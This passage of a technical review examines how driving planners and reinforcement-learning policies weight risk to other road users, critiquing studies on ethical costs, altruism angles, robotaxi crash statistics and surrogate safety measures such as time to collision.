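However, the calculation leaves out random variation between training runs. Two policies trained in the same way from different random starting points can drive differently, and testing them on more scenes won't show how much this variation matters. Li and Okhrin's results suggest that it is large. Li and Okhrin describe risk to others as falling with each tighter limit in both modes, but for the selfish policy it rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099. A tighter limit doesn't explain that rise of 0.038, which is larger than the ethical policy's lead of 0.028 at the strictest limit.

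Li and Okhrin also trained simpler versions, without the memory and without the selective replay, and the results add to the doubt. Without the memory, the ethical policy put others at more risk than the selfish one at all three limits, with a risk of 0.213 against 0.158 at the strictest. Across all the versions, the ethical policy was safer for others in five of the ten comparisons with the selfish one. Li and Okhrin's explanation is that the simpler versions failed to learn from the cost. This is plausible, because in the training runs they plot, only the full version stayed within its limit. If they are right, the benefit of counting others' risk depends on a training method that works unusually well.

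In November 2025 Li and Okhrin revised and renamed the study. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* uses two benchmarks and five random seeds, which partly accounts for chance variation between training runs. It reports 25% to 45% fewer conflicts than baseline methods at matched rates of task success, with measures of comfort within 5%. Task success has to be matched because a policy can easily avoid conflicts by not making progress. However, the comparison is with baseline methods in general, so the reduction doesn't isolate the effect of adding others' risk to the ego vehicle's.

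It is unclear whether the ethical policy favours others or is just more careful. At the strictest limit, it lowered others' risk by 28% and the ego vehicle's by 29% compared with the selfish policy. Li and Okhrin take the fall in ego risk as a sign that cooperative driving benefits the vehicle too, but general caution would explain such similar reductions just as well. The selfish policy also had slightly higher acceleration and jerk, which is consistent with that explanation.

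The costs themselves could produce this extra caution, because the same limit isn't equally strict in both modes. Suppose the ego vehicle's risk is 0.03 and a cyclist's is 0.09. The selfish cost is at most

10 × 0.03 = 0.30

The ethical cost multiplies each of its three terms by 3.33. The average risk and the gap between the risks are both 0.06, so those two terms alone come to

3.33 × 0.06 + 3.33 × 0.06 = 0.40

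and the worst-harm term adds more. The ethical policy therefore reaches a limit of 0.6 sooner and has to drive more carefully to stay under it. A selfish policy with a lower limit would be a fairer rival.

The exception is the loosest limit, where the ethical policy lowered others' risk by 17% and raised the ego vehicle's by 24%. This looks like a transfer of risk from others to the ego vehicle, but the difference in risk to others is least certain at this limit.

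### Risk from the other driver's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues start by observing that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter, either because a crash would harm one more than the other, as with a car and a truck, or because one knows more about the situation. For example, an automated car overtaking a slower one may track it precisely while passing through the other driver's blind spot. The automated car's software then classifies cutting in as safe, even though it seems dangerous to the other driver.

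Suppose, for illustration, that the ego vehicle estimates a 2% chance of a collision, while a driver who has lost sight of it would have to estimate 6%. If the crash would do a harm of 1 to the ego vehicle's occupants and 3 to the other driver, the two risks are 0.02 and 0.18. The other driver's risk is nine times as high because the driver's missing information triples the estimated probability and the crash would do the driver three times as much harm.

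Only one of these factors is about injury. The physical chance of a collision is the same for both parties, and a driver's ignorance of the other car raises it only if it changes what they do. It often would, since a driver can't make room for a car they haven't seen. The risk estimated from the other driver's side is therefore a useful warning that they may not help, but a lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

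The planner looks two seconds ahead and picks the movements with the lowest total cost, which includes a penalty for straying from the planned route and speed and another for risk. The risk penalty has three settings: egoistic, which uses the risk from the ego vehicle's perspective; altruistic, which uses the risk from the perspective of each of the others; and collective, which averages the two (λ = 1/2). The planner calculates severity from the energy of the crash.

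The researchers ran the planner in 683 scenarios, made up of 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 scenes recorded on a Californian motorway. The other vehicles follow fixed paths and don't react. There are still few good models of what other drivers know about an automated car, so the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. In one T-junction, the egoistic planner turns left ahead of the traffic, while the other two wait for a car to pass. In a merge, the collective planner speeds up into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty is low, but drops back to a wider one when it is moderate or high.

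Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on their uncertainty, and raised the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The average distance the ego vehicle covered stayed within 2% of the egoistic planner's in all three kinds of scenario.

The altruistic setting had the highest combined risk. It put the ego vehicle in much more danger without consistently making others safer than collective planning did. A likely reason is how the planner calculates risk from other drivers' perspective. Those drivers know where they are going, so the calculation treats their predicted paths as certain and only the ego vehicle's as uncertain. Only the ego vehicle's own risk calculation allows for errors in predicting what others will do. An altruistic planner leaves that calculation out, so it drives as if its predictions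 were perfect. In the merges with low uncertainty, it passed within 7.8 metres of the nearest vehicle on average, compared with 9.3 metres for the egoistic planner. This result is therefore not evidence that a high weight on others is harmful in itself, because the altruistic setting also removed a safety margin that protects everyone.

No training is involved, so luck in training can't explain these differences as it might explain Li and Okhrin's. But the percentages come without margins of error, and T-junctions make up 80% of the scenarios. The averaging formula, as printed, multiplies by the number of scenarios twice, which would give T-junctions about 97% of the weight. Neither planner consistently has the smaller spread of combined risk across scenarios. With low uncertainty, the collective planner's spread was half the egoistic planner's in T-junctions but nearly 50% larger in merges.

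The planner was minimising these same risk costs, so some improvement was to be expected. An independent measure, the average distance to the nearest road user, changed much less. Under collective planning, it stayed within 4% of its value under egoistic planning. The results also mostly reflect unequal knowledge. When the researchers switched viewpoints, their severity formula behaved so differently that it spoiled the comparison, so they applied the switch to speed only partly. They expect the risks on the two sides to differ more with a suitable formula.

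Tolksdorf and colleagues describe the ego vehicle's acceptance of a little extra risk as consistent with how people drive. They cite a representative German survey in which Krügel and Uhl showed people traffic situations and asked how an automated vehicle should behave. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others. This makes the collective setting easier to defend to the public, but it reflects what people say they want from a machine rather than how they drive.

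### Where self-protection runs out

The ego vehicle became safer under the ethical cost at two of Li and Okhrin's three limits, but less safe under collective planning in the other study. The difference in design probably explains this. The collective cost is an average, so a crash that threatens both sides equally is penalized the same as under the egoistic setting, and the planner can only improve how risk is divided. Li and Okhrin's ethical cost is often higher than the selfish one for the same situation, so it also encourages more caution overall, which protects both sides.

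They are easier to reconcile on the risk to others. Tolksdorf and colleagues didn't test a version without a risk term, so their 8% to 22% gain comes on top of whatever self-protection had already achieved. Li and Okhrin's figures suggest that self-protection achieves most of the reduction. Geisslinger's planner, which doesn't learn either, showed the same pattern. Expected serious injuries to everyone outside the ego vehicle fell from 16.38 with no risk term to 6.57 under the selfish planner and 5.58 under the planner that minimised average risk. Self-protection alone again accounted for about nine-tenths of the improvement.

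The last tenth went entirely to pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer far more in a collision than the self-driving car's occupants do, while injuries to people in other vehicles rose.

A planner that counts only the risk to its own occupants can choose differently from one that counts the risk to everyone. In a hypothetical example, the ego vehicle comes up behind a cyclist, with a car following closely. Squeezing past puts a risk of 0.1 on the ego vehicle and 4 on the cyclist, while braking puts 0.5 on the ego vehicle and 0.5 on the driver behind. The first planner squeezes past, since 0.1 is less than 0.5, and the second brakes, since 1.0 is less than 4.1. If the cyclist were replaced by a car of the same weight as the ego vehicle, squeezing past would put a risk of 4 on each of them, and both planners would brake.

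Li and Okhrin's test was poorly suited to detecting this kind of difference. All their policies lost 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so even the selfish one was trained to avoid them, and the results combine the risk to drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in one figure. The gap between selfish and ethical training might be wider if the reward counted only occupants' injuries, or if the test consisted of encounters with pedestrians.

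### Injuries outside automated vehicles on real roads

Robotaxis now drive enough for statistics on the people around them. Waymo compares its crashes over 220.6 million miles (355 million km) without a human driver, up to March 2026, with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The figures include crashes that were the other party's fault:

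| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% |
| With a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 340 | 13 | 96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 139 | 73 | 48% |

A September 2026 update extended Waymo's record to 271 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). An independent study over about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).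 The cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Even so, there is strong evidence that they injure fewer people outside the car than human drivers do.

Pedestrians appear to have gained more than cyclists in the table, but the counts are too small to show that the vehicle gives pedestrians moral priority. With six pedestrian crashes, the 95% range for the reduction runs from about 84% to 97%, and with nine cyclist crashes it runs from about 69% to 93%. More importantly, the comparison is with human drivers, who get tired and look away. A vehicle with better sensors and constant attention would hit fewer pedestrians even if its designers had given no separate weight to pedestrians' injuries, as long as it avoided contact.

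Airbag data alone don't show whether Waymo's cars protect their own passengers more than other people. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself were 95% rarer than for human drivers, at 0.06 per million miles instead of 1.11. Crashes that set one off in any vehicle occurred at a rate of 0.30 instead of 1.68. Subtracting the first pair of rates from the second leaves the crashes in which only another vehicle's airbag went off, and those were about 58% rarer, at 0.24 instead of 0.57. This smaller reduction could mean that the cars protect their own passengers first, but it could also come from other vehicles running into them. A car that hits the back of a stationary robotaxi may set off its own front airbags and none in the robotaxi, and front-to-rear crashes are the type that Waymo has reduced least.

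The records also leave out the crashes that would best show whether the car protects others. Waymo excludes crashes in which its car made no physical contact, even when the car may have contributed, because the police data on human drivers don't list vehicles that weren't hit. If two cars collide behind a merging robotaxi without touching it, the crash isn't counted. Each crash is also classed by the worst injury to anyone involved, so the overall injury rates don't separate passengers from people outside the car.

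A researcher who wanted to infer the weight given to other people's safety from the vehicle's behaviour would need moments when it could protect one party only by endangering another, along with the risks it had estimated for each option. The company could instead run the same software with two different weights and compare the results, which is easy in simulation but hard to justify on a public road.

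## How learned driving changes as the weight on others rises

In theory, the effect of a higher weight is easy to predict. Suppose training finds the best possible policy for

cost = own cost + β × others' cost

where own cost includes delay and everything else outside the others' term. Policy A is the best one at a low exchange ratio, a, and policy B is the best one at a higher ratio, b. This means that

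own_A + a × others_A ≤ own_B + a × others_B

own_B + b × others_B ≤ own_A + b × others_A

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves

(b − a) × (others_B − others_A) ≤ 0

If the surrounding traffic stays the same, raising the weight on harm to others never makes a perfectly trained policy cause them more harm, as the reward measures it.

Several experiments nevertheless got their best results at a weight between the extremes. This happened because of what the reward term for surrounding traffic measured, how well training worked and how other vehicles responded.

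### Making room for a merging vehicle

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, four automated cars share a simulated highway with 20 human-driven vehicles, one of which has to join from a ramp. The automated cars tell each other what they observe but not what they plan to do. Each learns to choose among five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The reward is roughly

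reward = cos φ × own driving + sin φ × (others' driving + merge bonus)

The reward for a car's own driving depends on distance, speed and smoothness. The part for other vehicles depends mainly on their speed, plus a bonus when the ramp vehicle merges. This bonus has about ten times the influence of the other terms, so it dominates training. None of the terms estimates injury.

The researchers trained cars at many angles from 0° to 90°. They scored each angle by averaging the percentage of test episodes with a crash and the percentage with a failed merge. The best angle lay between the extremes.

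The poor result at 0° is almost guaranteed. At that angle sin φ is zero, which removes the merge bonus, so cars on the highway get no reward for the outcome the test measures. The two percentages also largely count the same event, because vehicles in this simulator can't stop on the ramp, and any that fails to merge crashes into the barrier at the end.

That design also explains most of the study's largest effect, the difference between one altruistic car and several:

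| Altruistic cars | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| Several | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

Only 0.1% and 0.6% of episodes had a crash without a failed merge (the second column minus the first), so nearly all the avoided crashes were ramp vehicles hitting the barrier. On a real ramp, a driver who finds no gap can often brake instead.

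The researchers also built the scenario so that no single car could open a gap alone, and left out episodes in which the ramp vehicle would have merged easily without help. The table therefore doesn't show how often real merges need several considerate cars, though it does show that cars can learn to coordinate without sharing plans. In one episode, a car slows down and moves left to let the ramp vehicle in, then returns to the right when a human driver blocks its new lane. Meanwhile, the other automated cars speed up to make space.

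In a separate test, letting the cars observe the ramp vehicle helped it merge but reduced crashes only slightly. Failed merges fell from 4.2% to 1.7%, while crashes fell from 9.2% to 8.3%, so the share of episodes with a crash despite a successful merge rose from 5.0% to 6.6%.

A companion study by Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic*, uses a similar reward and also finds fewer crashes with altruistic cars. It compares only 0° and 45°, so it can't show whether a higher angle would do better or worse.

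### Keeping a gap in front and behind

Poots' merging policy involves one learning vehicle instead of four, which makes the effect of the angle easier to trace. Poots tested three angles over 100 merges each:

| Result | φ = 0° | φ = 45° | φ = 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicts (hard braking by at least one vehicle) | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| TTC with the vehicle ahead under 10 s | 0% | 3% | 9% |
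| TTC with the vehicle behind under 10 s | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Merges far from the centre of the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |
| Average merging speed | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

(Poots' text assigns the 3% at 45° to the vehicle behind, but the results table assigns it to the vehicle ahead.)

The collision counts are too small to tell us much. One collision in 100 merges is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to about 5%, and none in 100 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. The conflict counts are more informative, but their differences could still be due to chance. If the angle made no difference, a gap as wide as 9 against 2 would arise about 6% of the time, and one as wide as 7 against 2 about 17%.

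Even so, the reward function gives good reason to expect this pattern. The ego vehicle's own term pays for speed but penalises going faster than the vehicle ahead. The others' term penalises going slower than the vehicle behind. If both neighbours travel at the same speed, the reward lost per unit of speed is:

| | φ = 0° | φ = 45° | φ = 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging slower than the neighbours | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
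| Merging faster than the neighbours | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0 |

At 0°, merging too fast is penalized three times as much as merging too slowly, so the policy tends to merge too slowly and the driver behind closes in. At 90°, there is no penalty for merging too fast. The ego vehicle comes up behind the vehicle ahead and has to brake, and it braked hard in four of the seven conflicts at that angle.

Poots's reward function puts the gap ahead largely in the ego vehicle's term and the gap behind in the others' term. An extreme weighting angle therefore removes part of what keeps the merge safe, and only an angle in between keeps both terms. The altruistic planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested did badly for a similar reason: it ignored the only risk estimate that allowed for errors in predicting traffic.

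Off-centre merges were six times as common at 90° as at 45°, even though the others' term penalises merging away from the centre of a gap and that penalty is strongest at 90°. Perhaps the higher speed carried the ego vehicle towards the front of the gap. Training may also have worked less well at 90°, in which case part of the difference between the angles is not due to the greater weight on others.

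The weighting doesn't apply to the crash penalty, so the experiment shows how courtesy over gaps and speed affects a merge but doesn't test a higher weight on other people's injuries.

### Letting a pedestrian cross

In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) found that the average minimum distance between a car and a pedestrian grew as the weight on the pedestrian rose. They trained the car to drive along a 60-metre stretch of road while one pedestrian tried to cross. They set the weight with angles of 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, where a larger angle means more weight on the pedestrian, and trained a policy at each angle with each of two algorithms.

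At 0°, the car sped up to discourage the pedestrian from starting to cross. At 80°, it slowed down early to encourage them to cross. Each of the ten policies ran for 2,000 test episodes, and none hit the pedestrian. In half of those episodes the pedestrian ignored the car and walked out, and even the policy trained at 0° stopped.

An egoistic car stops because the 100-point collision penalty is part of its own reward term. The others' term rewards the pedestrian's walking speed while they cross in front of the car, and the reward is smaller if the car is close.

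Because the car's own term is multiplied by cos φ, raising the angle from 0° to 80° shrinks the penalty for hitting the pedestrian from 100 points to about 17, so a nominally more altruistic car loses fewer points for the collision. The penalty would vanish at 90°, which Crosato and colleagues didn't try. The high-angle policies they did try still stayed safe, probably because a car that slows early rarely gets close to the pedestrian.

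They also found that a high weight can have no effect. In their first attempt, every policy was aggressive, even at angles close to 90°. Their simulated pedestrian was cautious and waited for the car, so the car seldom received the reward for letting someone cross and never learned to seek it. They fixed this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crosses, for the first half of training. Once the car had learned to brake, they brought the cautious pedestrian back. Without that change, the reward function alone would have wrongly suggested that the car was considerate.

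### Delay across a city

Another study applies the same trade-off to choosing routes. It concerns delay and not injury, since nobody in it crashes. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt and the French town of Provins. After 300 simulated days of human driving, some vehicles become automated and learn new routes from this reward:

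reward = −own travel time − β × delay caused to everyone else

Measuring the delay a car causes requires simulating the day again without that car and comparing everyone else's travel times. With 40% of the 1,035 simulated vehicles in Ingolstadt automated, 10,000 days of training required more than four million extra simulations.

The table gives the change in travel time there compared with the all-human period. Positive numbers mean shorter trips:

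| β | Human drivers | Automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| 0.1 | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| 0.2 | about −1.0% | about +2.5% | about +0.4% |

A small weight on the social term reduced the harm to human drivers by about a third. Doubling the weight helped them only slightly more and cut the automated cars' own gain by a third, so traffic as a whole did worse. When the weight, β, was 0.5, results worsened further for the automated cars and for traffic overall. In Provins, total performance had worsened by the time β reached 1.

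The improvement for human drivers at β = 0.1 is fairly convincing, because it is about three times the standard deviation across training runs. The automated cars' extra gain of 0.05 percentage points is much too small to mean anything.

The failure at higher weights is surprising, because β = 1 ought to be best for traffic as a whole. At that value,

reward = −own time − (others' time with the car − others' time without it)

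= −everyone's total time + others' time without the car

The last term describes a day without the car, so the car's choice of route can't change it. The route with the highest reward is therefore the one that minimises everyone's total travel time, given the other vehicles' routes.

Psarou and colleagues conclude that too much weight on the social component can disadvantage the system, but poor learning seems a more likely explanation than too much altruism. A car's own travel time is a fairly clear number, while the delay it causes is a noisy sum of small changes to more than a thousand other trips, and a larger β adds more of that noise to the reward. The cars also learn separately, so they can settle on routes where no single car would gain by switching, even though several would gain by switching together. With better training, the best weight might be much higher than 0.1.

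### When every car waits for the others

Some problems with high weights would remain even with perfect training, because they arise when several cars all prioritize others at once. In Geary and Gouk's lane-change example, which involves no learning, two fully altruistic planners each try to let the other go first, and neither achieves its goal.

In a fleet of identical cars, no shared weight, even an intermediate one, reliably makes one car go first and the other wait. Each planner's preference in the example flips at λ = 1/2, so two cars with the same λ make the same choice, except at exactly 1/2, where each is indifferent.

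Geary and Gouk's improved version, in which each planner allows for the other's weight, doesn't help identical cars either. Its effective exchange ratio is

own λ × (1 − other car's λ) / (1 − own λ)

When the two weights are equal, this reduces to λ. That is less than 1 for any car that isn't purely altruistic, so both cars go.

The improved version works only when the weights differ enough. In simulations of 25 pairs of weights, it left 9 in conflict, compared with 13 for the plain λ form. A rule such as "first to arrive goes first" resolves the conflict more simply, because it treats the two cars differently even when they run the same software.

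Two cars that both go may crash, which is worse than the time lost when both wait. A designer who can't rule out such encounters therefore has some reason to err toward too high a weight on others, though a car that stops unexpectedly can be hit from behind.

### Whether people take advantage of cars that yield

People may also learn to take advantage of a considerate car. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, made the best-known version of this argument in 2018. Scientific American describes the situation as a game of chicken at a crossing. Pedestrians have more to lose in a collision, but local habits influence who gives way. Where drivers expect pedestrians to wait, stepping out is more dangerous, which gives pedestrians another reason to wait. A self-driving car changes the game because it behaves predictably and can't be distracted by a phone.

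A car's reliability can strongly affect whether pedestrians step out in front of it. As a rough calculation, suppose a pedestrian values crossing now at 1 and being hit at −10,000. They step out if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 10,000. They would therefore wait for a human driver who fails to stop once in 1,000 times, but step out in front of a robotaxi that fails once in 100,000 times.

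None of this depends on the weight on others. At φ = 0°, Crosato and colleagues' car stopped for a pedestrian who ignored it, purely to avoid the collision penalty. Lowering the weight wouldn't prevent people from stepping out in front of such a car, unless the designer also made it less reliable at stopping. The weight instead affects whether the car lets people in when it has no need to stop. People who exploit that mostly delay the car's passengers.

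An egoistic car can also exploit people's fear of being hit. Crosato and colleagues' 0° policy, for example, sped up to keep a cautious pedestrian waiting.

The field evidence is mostly anecdotal. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece, reports that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn that an automated vehicle won't insist on its right of way, though it describes these as edge cases. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, writes that Waymo's cars used to wait when another car reached a stop sign at the same time, and reliably let other drivers in. They have since become more assertive. That fits the idea that excessive politeness has drawbacks, but a company could make its cars more assertive just to shorten trips.

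Real robotaxis don't always yield, either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, December 2024) summarises an account by the journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, Waymo responded that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't yield.

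These accounts support only the claim that some people have noticed how cautious the cars are and some take advantage of it. They don't measure how often people step out or cut in front of robotaxis compared with human drivers at the same places, so it's unclear whether exploitation is common enough to cancel the benefits of a higher weight on harm to others.

Simulations can't answer the question unless the simulated people learn. In the merging experiments, human drivers follow fixed formulas regardless of how the automated cars behave. Psarou and colleagues let human drivers learn routes at first but switch that learning off when automated cars arrive. Their results do show mild free riding among the automated cars. When only the most influential tenth of those cars counted the delay they caused, their own trips became 0.18% longer than before automation, while the selfish cars' trips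 became 4.21% shorter.

### How far a middle weight carries over

If people did respond to polite cars by driving more aggressively, altruism could become more useful in some situations. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) varied how aggressive the simulated human drivers were. The aggressive drivers kept a half-second time gap and gave no weight to others when changing lanes, while the conservative ones kept a three-second gap. The advantage of altruistic cars over egoistic ones grew as the human drivers became more aggressive, because conservative drivers let the ramp vehicle in anyway.

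How a car drives also depends on the traffic it was trained in. Altruistic cars trained among conservative drivers did badly among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues believe these cars had learned to rely on human drivers to make room. Cars trained among moderate or mixed drivers adapted better. A car that drives well in one city may therefore need retraining for another, perhaps with a different weight on others.

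Both studies found the best setting between the extremes, but at very different points. Poots' best setting of 45° is an exchange ratio of 1, while Psarou and colleagues' best ratio of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 6°. The two rewards measure different things, so the numbers need not match.

The best weight can also depend on the test. If a researcher scores policies by the sum of everyone's risk, and the reward measures the same risks, a ratio of 1 is best by definition. If the score counts only other people's injuries, raising the weight can never worsen the score, provided that traffic is unchanged and training is perfect. The claim that some weight above zero beats none is more robust than a claim about the best weight, at least for whatever the reward's term for others rewards. But when that term rewards speed, the claim is weak evidence about injuries.

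Other design choices can matter more than the angle. Among aggressive drivers, altruistic cars with the neural network from *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* crashed in 21.3% of Valiente and colleagues' test episodes. Altruistic cars with a network that processes recent movements differently crashed in 3.1%. When Valiente and colleagues added a check that blocks any action whose predicted time to collision is too short, the crash rate fell to 0.2% or less, leaving few crashes that changing the weight could prevent.

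## Whether harm to others can be measured and attributed

Weighting harm to others has no effect on harm that the reward function leaves out, and some harm is hard to include. Suppose the ego vehicle moves into the next lane at 20 m/s, 16 metres ahead of car B, which is doing 25 m/s. B's driver reacts after a second and brakes at 5 m/s², down to 17 m/s. Car C is 20 metres behind B, also doing 25 m/s, and its driver is looking at a phone. About 4.3 seconds after the cut-in, C hits B at a closing speed of 8 m/s, while the ego vehicle drives on undamaged.

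Careless lane changes are a known fault in automated vehicles. In May 2026, US regulators opened an investigation into the developer Avride after 16 crashes, citing cars that changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. A recall of 223 vehicles followed in August, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

Common reward terms would treat the three-car crash very differently:

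| Term in the reward | What it charges for this crash |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's own collisions | Nothing, because nobody touches it |
| Ego vehicle's TTC below 2 seconds | Nothing, because its lowest TTC with B is 2.2 seconds |
| Risk over every pair that includes the ego vehicle | A little for the near miss with B, nothing for C hitting B |
| Other drivers' lost speed | B's loss of 8 m/s and any speed lost in the crash |
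| Hard braking behind the ego vehicle | B's braking, the same as if C had stopped in time |
| Crashes among nearby vehicles | A fixed amount, whoever caused the crash and however badly it hurt anyone |

Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, give an example of a term that reaches B but not the crash. Alongside a fixed collision penalty, their driving score subtracts an amount for each neighbour, proportional to

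(closing speed² + constant) / (2^lanes apart × distance)

At the cut-in, B contributes 25/16, or about 1.6, leaving out the constant. C's approach to B adds nothing, because the formula compares each neighbour only with the ego vehicle. But Walters and colleagues also give some vehicles a "gatekeeper", which runs 128 short simulations and overrides the vehicle's driving when the risk is too high. Each gatekeeper also counts the risks that neighbouring gatekeepers compute, so if B had one, the danger from C could affect the ego vehicle's decision.

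### From a cut-in to an injury

To charge the ego vehicle for injuries, a designer has to estimate whether B will brake hard, whether C will stop in time and how badly an impact would hurt someone. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for hard braking, 1% for C failing to stop and 2% for a serious injury if they collide. The risk is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0001

or one serious injury in 10,000 cut-ins. If each estimate could be half or double the true value, the answer could be anywhere from one in 80,000 to one in 1,250. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error would be nearer a factor of three than a factor of eight.

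The estimate about C is the weakest, because the ego vehicle's sensors can't reliably detect whether a driver two cars back is paying attention. Tolksdorf and colleagues exclude collisions between other road users from their risk measure.

Injury severity is easier to estimate once the impact speed is known. By the momentum formula, two cars of equal mass that collide at 8 m/s each change speed by 4 m/s, or 14 km/h. Waymo calls this speed change one of the most important predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both parties' speeds changed by less than 1 mph, so a count of collisions is a poor measure of injury.

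Before a crash there is no speed change to measure, so designers often use substitutes such as time to collision (TTC) and hard braking. In the three-car case, TTC misses the risk created by C's driver not looking. B and C are travelling at the same speed until B brakes, so the TTC between them is infinite until then.

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) found that in 51.2% of car-following moments in ordinary traffic, the following car was no faster than the car ahead, which makes time-to-collision (TTC) infinite. The researchers then simulated the car ahead braking and the follower reacting late. Of the moments that counted as safe under a TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds, 14.3% ended in a simulated collision. Raising the threshold to 4 seconds only lowered this to 13.6%.

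Those percentages aren't real crash probabilities, since the car ahead always brakes in the simulation. Most of the collisions would also be mild. The median closing speed was 5.4 m/s, which would change the speed of each of two cars of equal mass by about 10 km/h. Even at the 90th percentile, 8.3 m/s, the change would be 15 km/h, below the 19 km/h threshold for brain injury in the British crash study.

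There is also no agreed threshold for a dangerous TTC. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) classes anything above 2 seconds as risk-free, so the ego vehicle's TTC with B, 2.2 seconds, would count as risk-free. Tian and colleagues counted encounters below 4 seconds as conflicts, and Poots reported those below 10. Chen and colleagues write that TTC can work well within a single lane but generally does poorly across several.

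C hits B because B slows down, so hard braking is closer to the cause of this crash. But a penalty on B's braking is the same whether C is 5 metres behind or 100, and hard braking often prevents an injury.

None of these studies tests a stand-in against real injuries, which is difficult because injuries are rare and records are incomplete. According to Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, both crash models and stand-ins depend on sparse, noisy and under-reported data. Waymo cites a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes in the US are never reported to the police. TTC and hard braking are reasonable evidence that two vehicles nearly collided, but they only weakly indicate how badly anyone would have been hurt.

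A designer can avoid guessing how often drivers look away by asking how long they could look away without crashing. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure of this kind, the counterfactual safety margin, which is the smallest departure from normal behaviour that would cause a collision. In the three-car case, if C eventually brakes as hard as B did, the longest safe delay is

gap between B and C / speed B loses = 20 / 8 = 2.5 seconds

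A gentler lane change that slowed B by only 2 m/s would give C's driver 10 seconds. This measure covers a crash between two other vehicles and needs no injury model, but it does not account for how severe the crash would be.

### Traffic that can't react

A simulator can repeat the cut-in thousands of times and record what happens to B and C, but the result depends on how the simulated drivers respond. In log replay, the surrounding traffic repeats recorded movements. Nobody cut in front of B in the recording, so B carries on at 25 m/s and runs into the ego vehicle after 3.2 seconds. The policy is penalized for a collision that a real driver would have avoided by braking. Because B never brakes, C never hits B. If the designer corrects for the false collision by ignoring impacts from behind, the policy receives no penalty for the cut-in.

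Replay can also make other drivers too cooperative. *CounterScene* (2026) describes a recorded scene in which a vehicle merging from a side road yields to the ego vehicle. In a replay, it would yield no matter how the ego vehicle drove. When the researchers changed its behaviour so that it didn't yield, the two vehicles collided. A policy trained on the original recording could learn to rely on other drivers yielding, which they may not do.

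Several kinds of simulated traffic do react, with different results for the three-car case:

| Surrounding traffic | What B does | What C does |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Drives into the ego vehicle | Repeats its recorded path |
| Car-following formula | Brakes in time | Brakes in time |
| Copies of the learned policy | Brakes in time, once trained | Brakes in time, once trained |
| Models trained on human driving | Brakes roughly as people do | Usually brakes in time |

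Formula-driven traffic is the simplest kind that reacts to other cars. It is available in highway-env, which Walters and colleagues used, and in SUMO, the traffic simulator in which Chen and colleagues trained their policy. The formulas usually keep each car from hitting the one ahead, so a cut-in slows B and C but injures nobody. Simulated drivers trained in self-play, like those of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, crash too rarely to model someone looking at a phone well.

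Recent work, such as that of Cornelisse and colleagues, adds human driving data to make simulated drivers behave more realistically. But *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) points out that learned driving systems train mostly on data without incidents. A traffic model trained on such data would have few examples of drivers like C's. Simulated traffic can therefore be realistic in everyday driving and still produce too few crashes, or the wrong kinds.

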